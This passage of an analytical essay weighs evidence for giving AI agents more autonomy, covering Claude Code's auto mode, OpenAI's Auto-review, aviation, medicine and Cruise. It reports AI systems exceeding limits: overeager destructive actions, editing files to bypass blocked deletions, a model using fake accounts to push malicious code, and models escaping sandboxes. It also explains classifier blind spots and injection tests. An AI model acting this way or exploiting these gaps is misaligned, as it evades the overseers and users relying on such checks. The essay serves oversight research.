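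A firm can use far fewer trials if it combines evidence about the agent with evidence about a safeguard. Suppose the agent makes 300 payment decisions, all correct, and a rule that compares each payment with its order catches all of 300 seeded faults. The firm can then infer, with 95% confidence in each case, that the agent is wrong less than once in 100 payments and that the rule misses fewer than one fault in 100. If the agent and the rule fail independently, a wrong payment gets through less than once in 10,000 payments. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, but the firm can be only about 90% confident that both bounds hold.

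The weakest assumption here is that the agent and the rule fail independently. A forged order that fools the agent may also pass the rule's check, because the forged amount matches the invoice. If the rule missed half of the agent's real errors, the combined bound would be one in 200. Seeded faults should therefore include mistakes the agent made in parallel running and tricks that worked in red-teaming.

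Tests before release also assume that the agent behaves as it would in real work, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Partly for this reason, METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed most with how sensitive the company believed its alignment tests to be. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models later behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed that they were being tested. Parallel running on current invoices reduces this problem because the invoices are real, so the agent has fewer clues that it is in a trial.

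### Supervision as designed or as practised

The acceptable error rate of one wrong payment in 750 assumed that the bookkeeper catches every error, as the firm intended. If seeded faults show that she catches only one in five, removing her check adds only a fifth as many losses, so the acceptable rate rises to one in 150. The firm would then need 450 correct payments rather than 2,250.

The argument for using current practice as the baseline is that the step up would replace it. Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with the people who drive now, including those who are drunk, distracted or tired. Comparing the cars with an ideal driver could keep them off the road even when they are safer than human drivers. Similarly, a firm that compares its agent with a perfectly attentive bookkeeper could keep a check that takes time and catches few errors.

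The case for using the design as the baseline is that using actual practice rewards neglect, since the less carefully the bookkeeper checks, the less evidence the agent needs to replace her. The firm might also be able to improve her checking, for example with clearer prompts. Her mistakes and the agent's may differ in kind too. She might miss one wrong account number on a busy Friday, while an agent that misreads an invoice layout can repeat the error on every invoice from that supplier.

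To predict what will change, a firm should compare the agent with supervision as it is actually practiced, because supervision as designed doesn't exist. But beating poor supervision may not justify the step, so the owner should also compare the agent with the best checking the bookkeeper could keep up, such as a careful look at every new supplier and a tenth of the other payments. If that would stop more losses at a reasonable cost, he should try it first.

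Either baseline needs careful measurement. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382. Google's test cars had 11 crashes by 2015, seven of them too minor to require a report to the authorities. Comparing all 11 with the reported human rate would make the cars look worse than they were. Similarly, a harness logs every payment the agent gets wrong, but the joinery firm may have no record of the bookkeeper's errors when she paid suppliers by hand. The baseline also depends on which cases it includes. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving them out lowers the human death rate and sets a harder standard for driverless cars.

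### What survives a change of model

AI companies replace models faster than most firms could complete 2,250 payments. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and by mid-July Anthropic had a more capable model that its staff used heavily. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment risk than assessments of one model at release, partly because companies use new models before any public release.

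Developers do carry some evidence forward from earlier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that its findings on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's August 2026 report likewise uses experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. A stated scope shows when the old evidence stops applying, but somebody still has to test whether a new model falls within it.

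When the joinery firm switches to a new agent, whether its existing evidence still applies depends on what that evidence concerns. A test showing that the bank refuses payments above £500 remains valid, provided the new agent has no other way to pay. The firm's estimates of what an error costs also remain valid. The bookkeeper's detection rate still applies only if the new model makes similar errors and presents them in a similar way. A model that writes more persuasive explanations could make the same wrong payment harder to catch. Evidence that the old agent was incapable of something, or that it behaved well, does not carry over, so the firm has to assess the new agent on both.

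Repeating the test takes less work if the firm runs both models on the same 2,000 old invoices. If they give different answers on 30, the bookkeeper has to examine only those 30 to learn which model makes fewer mistakes. She would still miss any mistake that both models make, so the comparison can show that the new model is no worse than the old one, but not that either is good enough. She should also repeat the red team's successful tricks and have the team look for new ones, because a more capable model may resist an old forgery but find a way around a rule that the old model never tested.

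At the £100 limit, the firm needs 450 correct payments, or more than a year's work. If its supplier replaces the model every few months and the firm restarts the count each time, it will never reach 450 by watching live payments alone. It could ask the supplier to keep the old model available for longer, rely more on old invoices, or lower the limit until a few months of payments are enough.

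## How good was the evidence for Claude Code's automatic approval?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it took a step up on behalf of most subscribers at once.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode becomes an option, as a research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| 14 August | It becomes the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
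| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most of its Claude apps from the following week |

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives the first two dates, and Hall (2026) reported the August change in *PSA* on the day it took effect. Later versions of Claude Code extended the default to business customers, who at first had to opt in.

Anthropic had spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Its announcement therefore includes a safety claim and a baseline for judging it, and it excludes high-stakes changes. But Anthropic doesn't say there what result would lead it to bring the prompts back.

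The published figures also cover only Claude Code, where programmers can often undo a bad edit by restoring an earlier version. The October extension needed separate evidence because an email sent from another Claude app can't be undone that way.

### How auto mode decides

Actions run without review if they are read-only or covered by a narrow rule the user has written. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

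The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the tools' outputs because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, if an agent proposed to pay invoice 4471 and the bookkeeper had never mentioned that number, a classifier like this would have no information showing whether the agent had found the invoice or made it up.

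Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. Showing it only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but also made it block actions the user had clearly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns control to the person. In March, it ended the run at that point if nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude now keeps working when nobody is there, although the blocked action still doesn't run. An unattended agent can therefore keep trying other routes after 20 blocks.

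### The 52 overeager actions

The most informative test used 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in Anthropic employees' sessions. Anthropic calls them overeager, because the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. The company also tested the classifier on ordinary actions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
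|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. Anthropic accepted some added risk for convenience. A firm that feared a bad payment more than a delay might prefer the first stage alone.

Because the test covered only 52 actions, the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample was also favourable to the classifier in two ways. It included only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it left out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same actions to tune the first stage and to choose what information the classifier receives, and a system usually does better on cases that shaped its design than on new ones. However, the test dates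 from March, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Sonnet 5 by default and has more information, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, so it may miss fewer actions today.

The 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from a much larger sample. Anthropic reports that about 10% of auto mode sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so all the blocks at Gusto could be false alarms.

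### Errors about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had authorised. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the code's existing history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. The joinery firm's agent made the same mistake when it turned one approved surcharge into "surcharges approved", but the classifier makes it even with access to the user's original words. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

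The current rules are strict as written. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, but the classifier has to find it by rereading the conversation, and it can disappear when the harness summarises older messages.

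Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so a vague request is more likely to still be vague when the classifier has to interpret it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this kind of request. They wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the agent had to work out the limits. One prompt was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a computer cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to change.

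| | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions that changed something | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the classifier, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items instead, with the same effect. Suppose the joinery firm kept its suppliers' account numbers in a file in the agent's working folder. Auto mode would review a command to send money, but the agent could change an account number in the file without review.

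Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one model, in simulated settings, in April. Their result is best taken as a measure of how much auto mode depends on the user's wording. Auto mode may work well when the user names the exact job to cancel and badly when they say "those old jobs".

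### Sessions from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity Anthropic tested.

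This is the only evidence about harm in ordinary work, but users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have been more skilled or had safer tasks. Safer tasks are more likely because Anthropic's launch post recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, where an agent can do less damage. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

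Looking only at flagged sessions could also mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose they flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. At Anthropic's percentages, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions in every 10,000 would contain serious harm, so manual approval would look slightly safer. Different flagging rates could equally bias the comparison against auto mode. To find out which mode is safer, Anthropic would need to report the harm per session in each mode, including unflagged sessions, and preferably assign the starting mode at random.

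### Deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

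Across both sets, including the attacks Anthropic had used to make its improvements, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If the classifier had also started at 12% on the set Apollo kept back, the changes Anthropic reports would have lowered its miss rate to just under 8%. The exercise is good evidence that the improvements carried over to new attacks, but it doesn't show how often the classifier misses harmful actions in ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing methods, and lists what a user's authorisation means as an open problem, particularly for tasks that last hours or days.

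Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the test but did not see the scenarios. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. The upper bound on the success rate could be from one in 240 to one in 24, depending on how alike the repeated runs were.

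We also learn little about auto mode from the test, because the perfect score was due mostly to the models' own resistance. With no check, the same models fell for an average of 0.09% of attempts, or less than one expected success in 720 attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, unprotected models would get a perfect score about half the time.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection result. He doubted that any version could stop the agent from installing a harmful software package when a project's own instructions told it to. Later in August, he relayed an outside researcher's report that malicious code had run under auto mode, and that in a few cases auto mode had then blocked Claude's attempt to shut the code down. The AI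 Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent, both in their standard configurations. A perfect score on 72 fixed scenarios is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who keeps inventing new ones.

### What a command doesn't reveal

Willison's example points to a general weakness. The classifier reads a command, but the code that the command runs may cause the harm. The same command to clear a project's temporary files can delete only those files in one project but delete source code in another, depending on a file that the classifier doesn't read.

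*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, an alternative to auto mode. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. The paper compares Caper with auto mode on two sets of programming tasks. In the second set, the harmful behavior was inside an ordinary-looking tool, and each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

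| | Tasks ending in harm (of 682) | Tasks ending in harm when a tool hides it (of 102) | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Both the agent and the classifier in these runs used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures measure auto mode's design rather than the product people use. The runs with no check also used a different harness. On the 102 tasks with hidden harm, the nine-point gap between auto mode and no check could easily be due to chance. The comparison between the last two rows is more reliable because only the method of approval changed, but Wu and colleagues were testing their own invention.

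Making a classifier that reads commands stricter can't make it much safer, because the dangerous task and its twin look identical to it. Observing the commands' effects solves that problem, but only where a trial run is harmless. Caper can restore a deleted file but not reverse a payment, so the joinery firm's version would have to stop the trial before it reached the bank.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

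OpenAI introduced a similar check, called Auto-review, for its Codex agent in April 2026. When Codex needs files or network access outside its sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second agent instead of a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the automatic reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the seven refusals, so it had to stop for a person three times instead of 720.

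| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model reviews | Anything that isn't read-only, approved in advance or an edit inside the project | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| What it sees | The user's messages and the tool calls | These, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of invented ones |
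| When repeated refusals stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 |

The two miss rates aren't comparable, because inventing an overeager action is easier than finding one that somebody actually missed. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks actions that users would allow. But if users were approving requests out of habit, agreeing with them isn't evidence of good judgement.

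The injection results depend on which attacks OpenAI counted. The reviewer refused 99.3% of invented attacks that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload files. When the test also included attempts to delete or tamper with data, it refused 90.2%, although OpenAI considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

There is less independent evidence on Auto-review than on auto mode. Wu and colleagues left it out because most of the harm in their tasks happened inside the workspace, where Auto-review would not have checked it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The test therefore gives clearer evidence of a benefit from OpenAI's check than from Anthropic's own. Some of the improvement may be due to the sandbox, which full access switches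 off. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison in July, likewise traced a handful of accidental file deletions mostly to sessions with neither a sandbox nor Auto-review.

OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the check as an addition to good sandbox design, not a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues add that it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so results from the summer may not hold for later models.

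### Habitual clicking and careful review

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action. In August, it reported that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. These statements are compatible because the August tests compared auto mode with what users and paid testers did when they saw a prompt, and none of the tests included a group known to review carefully.

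Many users were hardly reviewing Claude's actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips nearly all checks. By June, 5% of active terminal users had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. For these people, auto mode adds a check and so reduces the agent's autonomy. But those who had chosen to skip checks by default kept that setting unless they accepted an invitation to change it. People who had never changed the setting switched to auto mode automatically, including any who had been reading every prompt.

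Despite the doubts about the flagged sessions and the injection test, the evidence supports Anthropic's claim about the average user, because the paid testers did so much worse than auto mode. Whether auto mode would be safer for a careful reviewer depends on how many overeager actions she already catches. Suppose it would miss 17% of them in her work too. Switching would then prevent nearly three-quarters of the errors that now get past her if she misses 60%, but would more than triple them if she misses 5%.

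## Who decides on a step up, and when is autonomy taken back?

Anthropic chose Claude Code's new default, judged the evidence for it, and would decide whether to reverse it. In older fields, the people seeking permission rarely do all three themselves.

| System | Who decides | On what record | How the permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long flights by twin-engine aircraft | The regulator, for each aircraft type and each airline | How often engines shut down in flight | The regulator shortens the distance allowed |
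| Medical training | A supervisor from day to day, and a committee for lasting permission | Several people's observations of one activity | A supervisor returns to the room, or the permission lapses through disuse |
| Driverless cars in California | The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), plus a second agency for taxi services | The company's own tests and its collision reports | The agency suspends or revokes the permit |

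### Twin-engine aircraft

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine. The FAA relaxed this limit as engines became more reliable. Its Advisory Circular 120-42 (1985) let approved airlines fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and a 1988 revision raised it to 180. Airlines call these rules ETOPS.

The FAA approves the combination of airframe and engine, then separately approves each airline that wants to use it on long routes. When the FAA approves a combination based on its service record, current US rules allow at most one engine shutdown per 20,000 engine hours for a 120-minute approval, one per 50,000 for 180 minutes, and one per 100,000 beyond that.

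The limits tighten because the remaining engine has to last longer. If failures are independent, the chance that the second engine also fails is about 1 in 10,000 during a two-hour diversion at the first rate and about 1 in 17,000 during a three-hour diversion at the second, so the longer diversion carries less risk.

An airline whose engines exceed a set shutdown rate over 12 months has to look for a common cause and report to the FAA within 30 days. The FAA can also reduce how far from an airport all airlines may fly an aircraft. In April 2018 it let Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines keep flying but cut their limit from 330 minutes from an airport to 140, because the engines' compressor blades were cracking. If one engine failed, pilots would have to run the other harder for hours, which could crack its blades too, so the two failures were no longer independent.

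Regulators can grant approval based on testing instead of a long service record. Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995 with permission to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, after an unusually heavy programme of ground and flight tests.

### Trainee doctors

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that hospitals grant trainees independence one activity at a time. In *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (2013), he set out five levels:

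1. The trainee observes.
2. The trainee acts with a supervisor in the room.
3. The trainee acts with a supervisor available quickly.
4. The trainee acts unsupervised.
5. The trainee supervises others.

A trainee can be at Level 4 for admitting patients and Level 2 for inserting a chest drain. Supervisors decide informally every day how closely to watch a trainee, while a committee makes the lasting decisions, using several people's observations. They consider trainees' skill and whether trainees know their limits and ask for help.

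Moving up a level depends largely on the supervisors' judgement, because no fixed number of successes is required. Taking autonomy back is easy, because a supervisor who has doubts can stay in the room next time. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (Ten Cate and Taylor, 2021) also recommends that each description give a period after which the permission expires if the trainee hasn't practised. Permissions for software agents usually stay in force until somebody removes them, however long ago the agent last used them.

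### Cruise in California

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and deploying them to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company can carry passengers and charge them. To apply for a deployment permit, a company describes the conditions its cars can handle, reports its testing and certifies that it considers the cars safe.

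In August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it began to pull over.

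The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, with no end date. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the suspension order, Cruise first showed officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to the US Justice Department that it had given federal regulators a false report that omitted the dragging.

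The DMV withdrew Cruise's permission to operate cars without a human driver but let it keep testing with safety drivers. The case also shows that a regulator relying on the company for evidence may not know when to act. The joinery firm would have the same difficulty if its only account of a payment came from the agent.

### OpenAI's reviews and pauses

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

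| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal systems | The model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

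OpenAI says that risk changes greatly when its staff start using a new model. Before that step, the company tests whether the model evades security restrictions. It also replays records of its coding agent's work to see how the new model behaves. Staff who use the coding agent normally have to leave Auto-review on.

OpenAI makes these decisions internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their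 most advanced models, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

OpenAI has taken autonomy back twice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

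OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. It now has a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitoring that automatically halts a job if a model reaches the internet. The automatic halt matters more than the 35-second limit, because most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the job. The central system also stops the models if it fails, which would be a sensible default for the joinery firm's bank connection too.

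### What outside evaluators can publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited outsiders to examine their models and safeguards. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR staff would have employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says Anthropic cannot veto the six evaluators' reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

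OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. One of them, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| Evaluator | What it can publish | What the company can keep out |
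|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence | Non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Two reports, including unfavourable findings | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

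None of these terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Transluce's full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's managers will see findings that the public cannot.

METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf because the details could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

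NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who said OpenAI's arrangement fell short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged the promise still unmet. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that by December the limits risked leaving Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

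*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic announced its terms, objects more basically that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, whereas an airline can't dismiss the FAA. Still, evaluators who can publish that a company refused a request give outsiders information that California's DMV lacked when it relied on Cruise's account.

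### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on supervision apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The joinery firm's invoice agent would normally fall outside them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it lists automation bias among the things supervisors should be aware of. An organisation using such a system must suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

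A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. However, if the system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An agent's growing memory could fit that exception if the provider had foreseen its effects, so a year of accumulated notes might not require a new assessment.

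The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict or recall them, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with the EU's code of practice for such models and with California's law on frontier AI.

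The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to 日本時事新聞, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in July during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. If the exemption covers such evaluations, the Commission can withdraw a released model but has little power over one still being tested, as this one was.

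Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, deals directly with agents but is voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, define when a person must approve an action, check that this approval remains effective, and roll agents out gradually. This is closer to a staged release than anything in EU law, but the framework does not specify what error rate would justify the next step, and no regulator approves that step.

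### Autonomy certificates

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate is a digital document that sets the highest of the five user-role levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The certifier runs private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for changes. Other agents can read the certificate, so an agent that finds suppliers could check whether another agent will stop for approval before paying them.

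A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, with a quicker procedure for minor changes. The FAA similarly approves each combination of airframe and engine separately. But aircraft engines stay in service for decades, while a model may last a few months. Agents that keep notes also change between renewals, even if their tools and model stay the same, and the proposal doesn't specify when changed notes would require a new certificate.

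It is also unclear who would issue them. The paper suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or companies. The institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". METR would face Gyges's objections about its independence, and a company paid by the developers it certifies would have a reason to be lenient.

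Even strict certification would not cover many decisions about autonomy, because they don't change the agent's level. The joinery firm, for example, could raise its limit for unprompted payments from £100 to £500 without leaving Level 4. The certificate also binds the developer, but the person who uses the agent may be able to switch off its checks.

### Users who skip the stages

Many users of Claude Code did that before automatic approval became the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command to run without a prompt. A rule that allows one harmless command would be a reasonable small step, but about 97% of these users had allowed every shell command or any script in a language such as Python.

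The share of users with such rules was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Of all users, 62% had bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks bypassed. Some of these users may have worked in isolated environments where the agent could do little damage. For the rest, a choice made to get rid of one annoying prompt removed most of the stages at once, without anyone first reviewing the agent's record.

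An airline pilot who finds the FAA's distance limit inconvenient can't extend it, because the FAA sets it. Companies that use Claude Code can similarly have an administrator set limits for users. The administrator can fix the starting mode for everyone or turn auto mode off, and can add actions that the classifier must always refuse, even if a user asks for them. The joinery firm's owner could likewise keep the payment limit in the bank's settings, where neither the bookkeeper nor the agent can change it.

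### Why autonomy is hard to take back

A rule for withdrawing autonomy is useful only if somebody can still do the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they reported practising little. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

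If bookkeeping is similar, the bookkeeper will still remember how to enter a payment after a year with the agent, but she is more likely to have lost the habit of noticing odd invoices.

Doctors who use AI may lose some skill too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced it to 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But the study wasn't randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

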